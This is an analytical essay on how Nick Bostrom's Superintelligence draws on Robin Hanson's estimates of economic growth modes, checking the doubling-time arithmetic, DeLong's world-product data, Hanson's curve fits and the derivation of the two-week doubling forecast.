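# Bostrom's use of Robin Hanson's economic growth modes in Superintelligence

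## What Bostrom says about past growth, and how much he rests on it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what might happen if people build machines that far exceed humans in general intelligence. He begins with economic history, using the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how fast the world economy grew when people lived by foraging, then by farming, then by industry. Growth was far faster in each period than in the one before. Bostrom reports that another speed-up of similar size would have the world economy doubling about every two weeks.

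Hanson had also debated the subject of *Superintelligence*. In late 2008 he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether generally intelligent machines could improve their own abilities very quickly, and their posts fill a book.

World product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, and the growth rate is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next. If that percentage stays constant, growth is exponential. An economy that produces 100 units and grows at 7% a year produces 107 units a year later, about 197 after ten years and about 387 after twenty. It doubles roughly every ten years, however large it gets. This doubling time is approximately 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, which here gives 0.69 / 0.07, or 9.9 years. Although the rate is constant, the yearly additions grow, from 7 units in the first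 year to nearly 14 in the eleventh.

### The opening pages of chapter 1

Bostrom first compares how long humanity has taken, at different times, to increase its output by enough to keep one million more people alive at subsistence level. A few hundred thousand years ago, this took on the order of a million years. By 5000 BC, after the adoption of farming, it took two centuries, and today, he writes, it takes ninety minutes.

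Bostrom gives the calculation in an endnote, and the arithmetic is correct. He puts a subsistence income at about $400 a year, so a million of them come to $400 million. He takes world product as $60 trillion and its growth rate as 4%, which means $2.4 trillion of new output a year, or about $274 million an hour. At that rate, adding $400 million takes 1.46 hours, or 88 minutes. Bostrom calls the result an order-of-magnitude approximation, which seems right, since the two older figures are counts of people and only the last is a sum of money. Combining these measures is reasonable as long as nearly everyone in the distant past lived close to subsistence, because output and population then rise together. Later, they grow at different rates. In an earlier essay, Bostrom (2009) wrote that average income can rise in the long run only if the economy grows faster than the population.

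The same endnote gives a figure for population alone, which looks like a slip, though nothing in Bostrom's argument depends on it. He says the world's population was growing by a million every week and a half, which would be about 35 million people a year, but the real increase at the time was around 80 million. The world was adding roughly one and a half million people a week, so he may have inverted the ratio.

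Bostrom then calculates that if the economy keeps growing at the pace of the past fifty years, the world will be about 4.8 times as rich in 2050 as it is today, and about 34 times as rich in 2100. Growth of 4% a year produces these figures over forty and ninety years, so "today" means 2010. The figures refer to total output, and the gain per person would be smaller if the population also grew.

Bostrom offers this projection mainly for contrast. He says steady exponential growth would have far less effect than another step change in the growth rate, and he cites Hanson's work on earlier changes. Hanson used historical data on output and population to estimate a doubling time of 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farming societies and 6.3 years for industrial society. He calls each of these periods a growth mode, a long period in which the economy grows at a characteristic exponential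 rate. A transition is the shift from one mode to a faster one.

Doubling times are a better guide to acceleration than the ninety-minute figure because they don't depend on the size of the economy. If the economy of 5000 BC grew at Hanson's farming pace, about 0.076% a year, it must already have been worth six or seven million subsistence incomes to add another million in two centuries. World product of $60 trillion is worth 150 billion subsistence incomes. So between 5000 BC and the present the economy became more than 20,000 times larger, while its growth rate rose about fiftyfold. Together these increases explain the fall from two centuries to ninety minutes, and the increase in size explains most of it.

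Bostrom notes in a parenthesis that, in Hanson's model, the present is still a mixture of the farming and industrial modes, and the world economy as a whole is not yet doubling every 6.3 years. That doubling time would mean growth of about 11% a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 4% means a doubling time of about 17 years. Taking 6.3 years as the present doubling time of the world economy therefore understates it by a factor of almost three.

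Bostrom says that if another transition were to occur, and if it were "of similar magnitude to the previous two", the economy would double about every two weeks. The figure comes from shortening the industrial economy's doubling time by roughly the same proportion as in the earlier transitions.

Bostrom's endnote credits the three doubling times to "Hanson (2000)", but the Hanson entry for 2000 in his bibliography is a paper about voting on values and betting on beliefs. The growth paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, is listed under 1998, as an unpublished manuscript that Hanson last revised in December 2000.

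### What Bostrom infers from it

Bostrom infers very little from past growth, and he says so before he gives any numbers. In the chapter's first paragraph, he writes that history seems to show a sequence of distinct growth modes and that people have taken this pattern to suggest a further, faster one. He then says "we do not place much weight on this observation" and adds that the book is not about "technological acceleration" or "exponential growth". A page or two later, he drops the word "singularity" because too many people have used it in too many senses.

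Bostrom describes a two-step argument from past growth to machine intelligence, but he attributes it to other people. Diagrams of economic growth, he says, may persuade some people that another drastic change of growth mode is coming. "These folk" may then reflect that an economy doubling in a matter of weeks is hard to picture without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. He does not say that he is one of them. He says that the case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises" or on extrapolating past growth, and that stronger reasons will follow.

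The diagrams he has in mind would do little to show whether growth came in separate modes. They plot world output on a linear scale, where ten thousand years of history look like a flat line that suddenly turns upward. A single constant growth rate also looks flat and then steep on such a scale over a long enough period. Identifying separate modes requires looking at the growth rates themselves.

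Bostrom comes close to arguing in his own voice only once in the passage. He grants that a two-week doubling time seems fantastic, but says people in earlier epochs might have found it just as preposterous that the economy would one day double several times within a lifetime. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects the figure because it sounds absurd, though it gives no reason to expect the economy to grow that fast.

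Bostrom opens his book with the growth record although he puts little weight on it, and at least one careful reader took more from those pages than he commits himself to. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, summarised the chapter for an online group that worked through the book week by week. In her summary, growth has become radically faster over time, and it has done so unevenly, perhaps in step with the farming and industrial revolutions. She infers that large changes in the growth rate are plausible, and that this makes it more plausible that human-level AI will arrive and bring unprecedented productivity. She also reasons in the other direction, from a forecast of very fast growth to the machines that such growth would seem to need. She concludes that economic history makes rapid growth through AI "more plausible than you might otherwise think".

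That claim is modest and seems defensible. Someone who felt sure that the world economy could never grow faster than a few per cent a year should feel less sure after learning that the rate has risen enormously before. But the claim goes further than Bostrom does, since he says only that other people may find the history persuasive. It is also only about what could happen, not when or why.

Grace says one would be happier predicting a third transition if a single explanation covered the first two, but she knows of none. People have proposed many causes of the industrial revolution, but none clearly stands out as the sort of thing that happens twice in history. Although there are only two transitions to learn from, she argues that the centuries without one also provide plenty of evidence, because any explanation must account for them too. Her notes also mention that for several millennia the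 growth rate appears to have risen roughly in step with the size of the economy, a pattern that would not require separate modes.

Shortly after the growth passage, Bostrom makes the much bolder claim that the train of machine intelligence might not even slow down at "Humanville Station" and is "likely to swoosh right by". One commenter in the reading group's discussion complained that he offers little justification near the claim, and that some readers might conclude he believes important things on thin evidence. The commenter suggested adding a pointer to chapter 4, which would have helped because he argues for the claim there.

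### The separate argument of chapter 4

Chapter 4 is about what Bostrom calls the takeoff, the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. He sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, which leaves time for new institutions and treaties. A moderate one takes months or years. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, so people can rely only on preparations they have already made.

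The growth record does appear in this chapter, on the other side of the argument. Bostrom concedes that a slow takeoff may look the most probable of the three. The nearest historical parallels to such a change are the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, and the first played out over centuries to millennia and the second over decades to centuries. Measured by speed and magnitude together, he says, the base rate for a fast or moderate takeoff is zero. He then argues that a takeoff will probably be explosive anyway, so the case he goes on to make has to be strong enough to outweigh the historical precedent. It starts from an equation:

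$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom admits that the expression is only qualitative until someone says how to measure the quantities in it, but it is useful for splitting one question into two.

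Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could well be low around the human level. A project might lack only one last insight. It might be able to buy far more computing power as soon as its system proved useful. Or a machine that could read with understanding might get through a large library in weeks. Optimization power should rise at the same time, at first because success attracts money and researchers. Later the machine reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point beyond which most of its further improvement comes from its own work.

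Bostrom gives two examples of growth after the crossover, both only as illustrations. In the simpler one, recalcitrance stays constant and the machine supplies all the effort, in proportion to its own intelligence $I$. Then $dI/dt = I/k$, with $k$ constant, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of about $0.69k$. In the other, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and outside researchers supply a constant effort $c$, which at first doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. Once the machine's own effort counts as well, the equation becomes $dI/dt = (c + I)I$, and growth is hyperbolic. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, later ones take less and less time, and the curve reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover. Real machines would run into physical limits first. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but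 he doesn't rule out a slow one.

Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, rebuilt the argument in ten steps for the reading group, filled in the assumptions that Bostrom leaves unstated, and wrote that she did not think it held. She most doubted the step claiming that strong effort against low resistance either produces explosive growth by itself or means that the crossover is near. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. Its employees might spend a couple of minutes a day searching, so they would save about 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement would come about 1.0005 times as fast. An organisation can be very good at what it does and still get nearly everything it needs from the rest of the world, and in that case the crossover is a long way off. Grace also notes that Hanson had reviewed the book and doubted that a single project could quickly match the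 capacity of the whole world.

Another objection in the same discussion, which later developments have supported, was that a machine able to read at enormous speed would presumably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers of large language models have since trained them on vast amounts of internet text from the start, so much of the easy gain from reading it has come on the way to human level.

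Bostrom does not cite Hanson's growth-modes paper anywhere in the chapter or its endnotes. The only work by Hanson he cites there is a different manuscript, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, in a note on attempts to model an intelligence explosion with growth theory. He says in the note that such models have pointed to the potential for extremely rapid growth once digital minds arrive. He also warns that growth theory is poorly developed even for the past, and that for now such work is better at supplying useful concepts than "authoritative forecasts".

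## How Hanson drew three doubling times from two million years of data

The figures below are from the 3 May 2000 version of Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Hanson's preferred model in that version gives the three doubling times that Bostrom quotes. Hanson fitted two formulas to 54 estimates of world product from two million BC to 2000 AD. Most of the estimates rest on very little evidence, and the two formulas give different growth rates for an industrial economy.

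### The world product series

Nobody measured world product before modern times, so the economist Brad DeLong estimated it back to one million BC by multiplying estimates of population by estimates of income per head. DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) uses population figures compiled by the economist Michael Kremer and, for incomes since 1820, the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison.

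DeLong had to infer earlier incomes from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when incomes were higher, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. He assumed the same relation held before 1820. Early populations barely grew, so their estimated incomes are close to subsistence. In his preferred series, average income is $92 a year in one million BC and $138 in 1500 AD, in 1990 dollars.

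When DeLong republished the paper in Equitable Growth in 2014, he admitted that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from slow population growth to poverty. The reasoning is sensible, because a well-fed preindustrial population can grow by about 2.5% a year, while the world's population grew by only about 0.07% a year from 5000 BC to 1345. Skeletons also show that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, against 69 today. Both are good evidence that people were poor, but they don't measure what people produced. Hanson's farming figure therefore mostly reflects population growth. Growth of 0.07% a year means a doubling time of about 990 years, not far from his 909.

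DeLong also made a large adjustment to the modern data. Maddison's figures leave out the benefit of new kinds of goods, and DeLong reckoned that about three-quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800. So he multiplied the growth of output per head since 1800 by a further factor of four, which he said he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Spread evenly over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to each year's growth. DeLong also published a series without the adjustment, but Hanson used the adjusted one, which DeLong preferred. The programmer Hal Finney, who commented on a draft of Hanson's paper in March 2000, was alarmed to find such a factor in the data. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Finney (2000) quotes passages showing that the draft compared results from both series. The May version doesn't report the comparison.

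Hanson had few other data sources to choose from. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review written for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found that only two attempts to estimate long-run world growth, DeLong's series and the Maddison Project, came close to best practice.

### How thin the foraging figure is

DeLong's three oldest population figures came from a single 1960 article, which Hanson dismissed as forty-year-old speculation. He replaced them with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people around two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The next figure in the series is DeLong's 4 million people in 10,000 BC.

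The foraging growth rate depends almost entirely on these numbers. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million is a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings. Over 1.99 million years, that is one doubling every 230,000 years, close to Hanson's fitted figure of 224,000.

The estimate of half a million people for 750,000 BC falls close to the line between the other two. It implies a doubling every 221,000 years before that date and every 247,000 years after it, which is weak support for steady growth. The estimate comes from multiplying the population density of recent hunter-gatherers by the area that people then inhabited, so it depends largely on a guess about land. The starting figure of 10,000 comes from a study of genetic evidence. According to The University Record's *Study puts 'Eve theory' of human evolution to rest*, a University of Michigan report on that study, the genetic data do not disprove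 a simple model of exponential growth over the period. The data could also fit many other population histories.

The number of growth modes Hanson found depended on his data. His March 2000 draft, which used older population figures, had two foraging modes. The economy doubled every 1,367,000 years in the first and every 130,000 years in the second, which began around 691,000 BC. In April, Hanson (2000) announced a revision and said he had modified the prehistoric figures, and the May version has only one foraging mode. The farming and industrial doubling times hardly changed.

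The average pace of foraging growth is better supported than the number of modes. In the older figures, the population was 125,000 in one million BC and doubled five times by 10,000 BC, or once every 198,000 years on average. "Roughly 200,000 years" therefore seems fair as an average, but there is much less evidence that foragers' output grew at one steady rate. Hanson later wrote in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data on the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

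The farming era has many more data points, and its growth was far from steady. In DeLong's preferred series, world product rises about 2.5-fold between 1000 and 400 BC, then only about 1.3-fold over the next thousand years. A constant doubling time of 909 years would give increases of 1.6-fold and 2.1-fold over the same periods. Hanson says the main errors in his fit seem to be fluctuations of this kind, lasting 500 to 1,500 years. DeLong's later rough index of technology, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, is similarly uneven. He guesses that it grew by 0.060% a year from 1000 BC to 150 AD and by 0.007% a year from then until 800.

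### Adding exponentials together

Hanson's simpler formula treats world product $W$ as a sum of exponential terms:

$$W(t) = c_1 2^{t/d_1} + c_2 2^{t/d_2} + c_3 2^{t/d_3} + c_4 2^{t/d_4}$$

Each $d$ is a doubling time, and each $c$ sets the size of a term at some starting date. The slowest-growing term starts out largest. A faster-growing term eventually overtakes it, however small it starts, and the whole economy then grows at close to the faster rate. Hanson chose the values that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of world product.

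This sum had an average error of 1.8%, but it needed four terms. Two of them had natural names, hunting and farming, and a third, with a doubling time of 15 years, could plausibly be industry. The fourth doubled every 58 years and was the largest from 1730 to 1903. Hanson could not say what it stood for and labelled it "??" in his table. It seems to be there because a plain sum changes too abruptly from farming to industry, and an extra term in between slows the change. With three terms the fit was visibly much worse.

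Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Hanson's formula, read literally, also implies that the beginnings of every later economic revolution were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, growing at their own fixed rates. An industrial sector that doubled every 15 years would have had to start absurdly small, at less than one part in $10^{40{,}000}$ of its size in 1903. Hanson doesn't need this reading, and he suggests a more sensible one, in which a faster mode cannot start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. But then the formula only describes the path that growth took and doesn't explain it.

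### The CES combination

To get rid of the unexplained term, Hanson replaced the plain sum with a CES combination. The letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution, and economists normally use the formula to describe how easily one input to production can replace another. For two growth modes $x$ and $y$ it is

$$C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

and for three modes Hanson applied it twice, combining hunting with farming and then the result with industry. The power $a$ controls how sharp the transition is. If $a$ is 1, the formula is the plain sum again. If $a$ is very large, the economy simply follows whichever mode is larger and switches at the moment they cross. The reason is easiest to see in the growth rate of the combination, which is a weighted average of the two modes' own growth rates, $g_x$ and $g_y$:

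$$g = \frac{x^a g_x + y^a g_y}{x^a + y^a}$$

The weights shift from the old mode to the new one quickly when the power is high and slowly when it is close to zero.

The fitted powers were 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the transition from farming to industry. With Hanson's parameters, the weight on farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or less than three farming doubling times. The same rise in the weight on industry takes about 430 years, or nearly seventy industrial doubling times. With a power of 1, it would have taken about 40 years. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so one displaced the other, whereas industry and farming helped each other grow.

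Here are the two fits side by side. The dates show when each term begins to dominate.

| Growth mode | Sum: doubling time | Sum: date | CES: doubling time | CES: date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

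Bostrom reports only the CES figures, which Hanson also preferred, but the CES combination fits the data only slightly better than the sum. Both formulas have eight adjustable numbers. The average error is 1.7% for the CES combination and 1.8% for the sum, and the CES combination's total squared error is 8.5% smaller. Yet the industrial doubling time is 6.3 years with the CES combination and 15 years with the sum. Both formulas fit far better than a single hyperbolic curve, which had an average error of 10%.

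The errors are also larger than they look. They must be percentages of the logarithm of world product, because world product swung too widely in the farming era for a formula to miss it by only 1.7% on average. Hanson measured output as the number of people it could support at subsistence, about 200 million in the year 1 AD. An error of 1.7% in the logarithm of that number is an error of nearly 40% in the number. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that Hanson's paper, like most of this literature, never deals systematically with how to measure quality of fit. That criticism seems fair, and it matters most where two formulas fit almost equally well.

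The sharp transition to farming in the CES fit may also be unreliable. The fit places most of the change between about 6000 and 3700 BC, but in *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects the transition from foraging to farming to have been about as smooth as the one from farming to industry, with growth speeding up gradually from about 100,000 years ago to about 5,000 years ago.

In the draft that Finney read, industry began to dominate in 2019. He asked whether agriculture could still be producing more than industry. Agriculture wasn't, and the model doesn't require it to be. The date is when the two weights in the growth formula become equal, and with a power as low as 0.094, the weights have little to do with shares of output. Hanson calculated that industry had already made world product nearly 600 times what the earlier modes alone would have produced, yet the farming mode still had more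 than half the weight in 2000. In the May version, he accepts that much of the non-farming economy must count as part of the "old" mode. He looked for something else that might define the new mode and found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and the number of American engineers every 10. He took this as a weak hint that the new mode was the growth of scientific knowledge.

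### Testing the fits against the twentieth century and after

Hanson tested how well the two formulas could predict by refitting them to data up to 1900 and calculating how much world product would grow by 2000. The sum of exponentials predicted growth by a factor of 35, and the CES combination predicted a factor of 22. The actual factor was 37, so the sum of exponentials was much closer, although Hanson liked it less.

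Hanson traced the CES model's error mainly to timing. With data up to 1900, the fit put the industrial transition at about 2060 instead of 2020, but its industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as in the full fit. He concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates. This close agreement shows only that two versions of the same formula gave similar doubling times, neither of which had been observed. DeLong's preferred series doubles about every 26 years in the last quarter of the nineteenth century.

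The test also depends on DeLong's adjustment for new goods. The 37-fold increase comes from the preferred series, which includes the adjustment, and without it the increase is about 19-fold. About half of the growth factor Hanson was trying to predict was therefore an assumption, which DeLong had applied at the same constant rate in both centuries. The lower figure does not make the CES forecast of 22 nearly right, because Hanson had fitted that forecast to nineteenth-century data that included the adjustment.

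Finney doubted that industry could sustain a doubling time of 6.3 years, when 15 or 58 seemed more reasonable. Hanson replied the same day that growth in the middle of a transition is only half what it will be at the end, so a 15-year doubling time over the previous half century was consistent with the model. He had started from that number, describing the current mode as one in which the economy doubles every 15 years when he announced the first version of the paper in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998). He continued to distinguish the current doubling time from the one the economy was approaching. In Econlib's *Nonlinear think* (2004), he wrote that the economy was doubling about every fifteen years and slowly approaching six, and his discussion of Bostrom's book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, also gives the present figure as fifteen.

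The published parameters imply a growth rate for every year, so the reply can be checked. In 2020 farming and industry have equal weight, so growth should be the average of their rates, 0.08% and 11% a year. That is about 5.5% a year, with a doubling time of 12.5 years.

Roodman notes that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out at 3.6% a year, but the CES fit implies that it should have grown about 2.7-fold. Some of the gap arises because the fitted data include an adjustment for new goods that ordinary statistics leave out. Adding 0.7 points a year for new goods raises the increase to about 2.3-fold, which closes a bit less than half of the gap.

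The next table compares average yearly growth in the CES fit with growth in DeLong's two series and, for the last period, with Roodman's doubling. The CES column is calculated from Hanson's published parameters. The 4.3% in the last row is based on the assumption that the new-goods adjustment continues at its old rate.

| Period | CES fit | With new-goods adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
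| 1900–1950 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 1950–1970 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 1970–2000 | 4.6% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 2000–2019 | 5.2% | 4.3% | 3.6% |

Hanson's reply to Finney holds up for the half century he was talking about, since the fit and the adjusted series both grow at between 4% and 5% a year from 1950 to 2000. A bigger problem is that growth rises in every period of the fit, whereas in the data it peaks between 1950 and 1970 and then falls. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's series without the adjustment, also finds that the acceleration of growth has reversed over the past half century. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, output per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

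Two decades of disappointing growth don't refute a curve fitted to two million years of data, especially since Hanson already considered its dates unreliable. Moving the transition to 2060 and leaving the rest of the fit unchanged gives growth of a little over 4% a year from 2000 to 2019, close to the adjusted figure. But that change would make the fit worse for the twentieth century, and the curve would still show growth rising when the actual rate was not.

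The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is therefore itself an extrapolation. In the fastest five-year stretches of DeLong's preferred series, in the early 1950s and the 1960s, the economy grew about 5.7% a year, a rate that doubles it in 12 years. With the published parameters, growth would reach 7.7% a year in 2100 and 9.8% in 2220, when the economy would still take 7.1 years to double.

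## From two past jumps to a two-week doubling time

The two-week doubling time that Bostrom quotes comes from dividing Hanson's 6.3-year doubling time for the industrial economy by the speed-up from an earlier transition. This calculation concerns only the size of the jump. Treating the result as a forecast requires assuming that another transition will come, that it will raise the growth rate about as much as earlier ones did, and that no limit will keep the economy from reaching the new rate. A forecast about AI also requires assuming that machine intelligence will drive the transition.

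### Deriving the figure

In the CES fit of May 2000, the doubling time fell from 224,000 years to 909 years with farming, a 246-fold speed-up, and then to 6.3 years with industry, a 144-fold speed-up. Another 246-fold speed-up would reduce the doubling time to 9 days, and another 144-fold speed-up would reduce it to 16 days.

Hanson adds a third sample from evolution. Fossils suggest that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years after the Cambrian explosion, some 550 million years ago. The foraging economy grew 152 times as fast. If the next speed-up were as large, the economy would double every 15 days. The three estimates are within a week of each other, and Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But he concedes that the size of the largest brain isn't directly comparable with world product.

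The precision also depends heavily on that third sample. Hanson assumes that every speed-up is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. If we also assume that the logarithm of the speed-up follows a bell curve, the standard formula for a 95% prediction range, applied to only the two economic transitions, puts the next doubling time between 49 minutes and 12 years. Adding animal brains narrows the range to three days to eight weeks.

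Even these ranges take the CES fit as given. Hanson's other formula, the sum of four exponentials, fits the data almost as well and gives very different answers:

| Speed-up that repeats | Next doubling time, CES fit | Next doubling time, four exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to hunting | 15 days | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 9 days | 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 16 days | no single jump |
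| Farming to the unnamed mode | no such mode | 1 year |
| Unnamed mode to industry | no such mode | 4 years |

The estimates in the last column range from under three weeks to four years. The longer ones come from the unnamed mode, which splits the rise of industry into two smaller jumps. Hanson had reason to distrust that mode, since he couldn't say what it represented. Still, the choice between two curves that fit about equally well determines whether the next economy's projected doubling time is measured in days or years.

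If the next jump is as large as the Industrial Revolution, the calculation uses the 6.3-year figure twice, as the starting point and to measure the jump, so the result is sensitive to it. The new doubling time is 6.3 × 6.3 / 909 = 0.044 years, or 16 days. Replacing 6.3 years with 15, which is closer to the economy's actual doubling time, gives three months.

Hanson seems to have mixed the two figures in "Economics Of The Singularity", an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He writes that the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, that past transitions sped up growth 60- to 250-fold, and that a repeat would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His range is roughly right only if the starting figure is 6.3 years.

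The foraging data can also change the projected doubling time. Hanson's March 2000 draft had two foraging modes, and the second was only about ten times as fast as the first. A tenfold speed-up would shorten a doubling time of 6.3 years to about seven and a half months.

The forecast changed as Hanson revised the paper. When he announced the first version in June 1998, he expected the next doubling time to be "between one month and four years". By April 2000 he had shortened it to weeks, which he called "a fantastic and radical prediction". In May he wrote that the conclusion seemed hard to escape. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the history "weakly suggests" a doubling time "measured in days, not years", a more cautious wording that suits the evidence better.

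### When the next transition would come

To estimate when the next transition would come, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of world product. In the CES fit, world product doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode and 7.6 times during farming. It had already doubled more than 9.2 times during industry by 2000, so on that assumption the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come in 2072.

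Hanson also tried counting only the doublings of the industrial term after it becomes dominant, which happens in 2020 in his fit. Adding 7.6 or 8.9 doublings of 6.3 years each gives 2067 or 2075, and adding 16 gives 2120. The corresponding dates in the four-exponential fit are 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

The dates are so scattered that it's hard to see what could count against the forecast. Hanson trusted his dates less than his growth rates. In his post on Overcoming Bias, he expected a change "within a century or so" to an economy that doubles every month or faster. One commenter replied that this is not much of a prediction, since most readers will be dead before anyone can check it.

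An early version of the forecast was easier to check. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper on machine labour from the same year as the first growth paper, Hanson reported a median projection that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, though he warned that the uncertainty was large. The world economy was not growing anywhere near that fast in 2025. The miss is evidence against the projected date, but it is little evidence of how fast a new mode would be if it came.

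### Whether two transitions make a pattern

In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, Holtz objects that people may be calling two events "phase shifts" to convince themselves that some simple law lies behind them. He asks why anyone should expect a third, let alone a seventh, or expect them all to follow a formula with a handful of parameters. The forecaster Ege Erdil replies that nobody can assume this in general, or assume that the present growth rate will continue forever.

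Erdil's reply is correct but limited. Two large jumps are good evidence that growth rates can jump, and someone who assigns no chance to a third is ignoring that evidence. But the two jumps are weak evidence that a third will come in any given century, and even weaker evidence of how large it would be.

If the past jumps shared a cause, people could check whether it was about to operate again. Hanson suggests that a faster mode cannot start until the economy reaches a minimum scale. In a variant, a larger economy produces more attempts to find a new mode, so a discovery becomes likely at roughly a certain size. Either version would explain why farming did not begin a million years earlier, but not why the next mode would be a hundred times faster than the current one. The threshold for the next mode could also be any size the economy has not yet reached.

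So Grace is still right that no accepted explanation singles out these two events. The economic historian George Grantham divides world history much as Hanson does, into three steady states and two transitions, and he ties the transitions to the domestication of plants and animals and to engines that turn heat into mechanical work. But he also notes that industry raised income per head for more than two centuries, while the gains from nine millennia of farming went almost entirely into population growth and left people hardly richer, or even poorer. Many historians trace the Industrial Revolution to wages, coal, institutions or culture more than to any one invention.

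In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) offered another mechanism, arguing that technology sets the demand for investment and human nature sets the supply. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits rates of return. In a fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits investment. This gives a reason why growth might jump, but it describes only one slow mode and one fast one, so it doesn't explain why there were two earlier jumps of similar size.

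Limits on growth are a separate problem. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year and roughly $10^{78}$-fold in ten years, a factor within the range of estimates for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hanson accepts that such growth could not last. He calculates that even a mode with a two-year doubling time would be over in forty years if it lasted for twenty doublings, which is more than any mode has lasted so far. He expects the economy to hit fundamental limits within a few decades after that at most. He also allows that the economy may already be near a limit on growth rates, in which case no faster mode is possible.

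A limit on the growth rate seems the more serious worry for the two-week figure. The economy would have to double its useful output in two weeks, including any factories, power plants and computers needed to produce it. Hanson's best evidence that something can grow quickly is computer hardware, which he says had been doubling every one to two years for decades. That is much faster than the economy grows, but at least 25 times slower than doubling every two weeks.

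### What machine labour would do to growth

Hanson argues for the machine premise by elimination. Improving one small sector can't speed up the whole economy much, because the other sectors soon hold it back. In IEEE Spectrum he notes that farming, mining, energy and transport are each only a few per cent of a rich economy, and that even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of American output. Wages were about two-thirds of all income, so replacing human labour is the obvious candidate for an innovation that could multiply growth.

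This reasoning identifies what a third transition would probably need. It doesn't establish that one will happen, and it gives no growth rate. For that, an economist needs a model of machine labour, and Hanson built one in 1998. Output depends on general technology, labour, computers and other capital, and machines that are intelligent enough count as labour. Once growth is steady, its rate is

$$g = \frac{g_A + \alpha g_H + \gamma p}{1 - \beta - \gamma}$$

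Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of general technology, $g_H$ that of the human population, and $p$ the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ measure the importance of human labour, computers and other capital.

Hanson set $g_A$ at 1% a year and $g_H$ at 1.5%, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, so $p$ is about 35%. Before machine intelligence, $\alpha$ is 0.25, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.02. The formula then gives 0.0207 / 0.48, or 4.3% a year. When machines can do every job, labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers, and the formula gives 0.1036 / 0.23, or 45% a year. The economy then doubles in about 18 months instead of 16 years.

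Hanson called these parameters conservative, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising all the weights by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months. If technology improves with experience, shifting even a small part of human labour's weight to machines can make growth accelerate without end. But he also assumed that people can build any kind of capital and put it to work instantly, which removes one of the main obstacles to very fast growth.

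The model's central result is a tenfold speed-up in growth, far less than the 144- or 246-fold jumps in the growth record. This supports the idea that machine labour could bring unprecedented growth, but the resulting doubling time is about 35 times longer than the 16-day figure.

More recent models describe in more detail the period when machines can do some jobs but not others. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), spending on computing power increases the share of tasks that AI can do, which raises output and leads to more spending on AI. It assumes that AI progress comes mainly from computing power and better algorithms. Unlike Hanson's model, it includes the costs of expanding capital quickly, and users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. But it leaves out data shortages and assumes a fixed set of tasks, although new kinds of work could appear.

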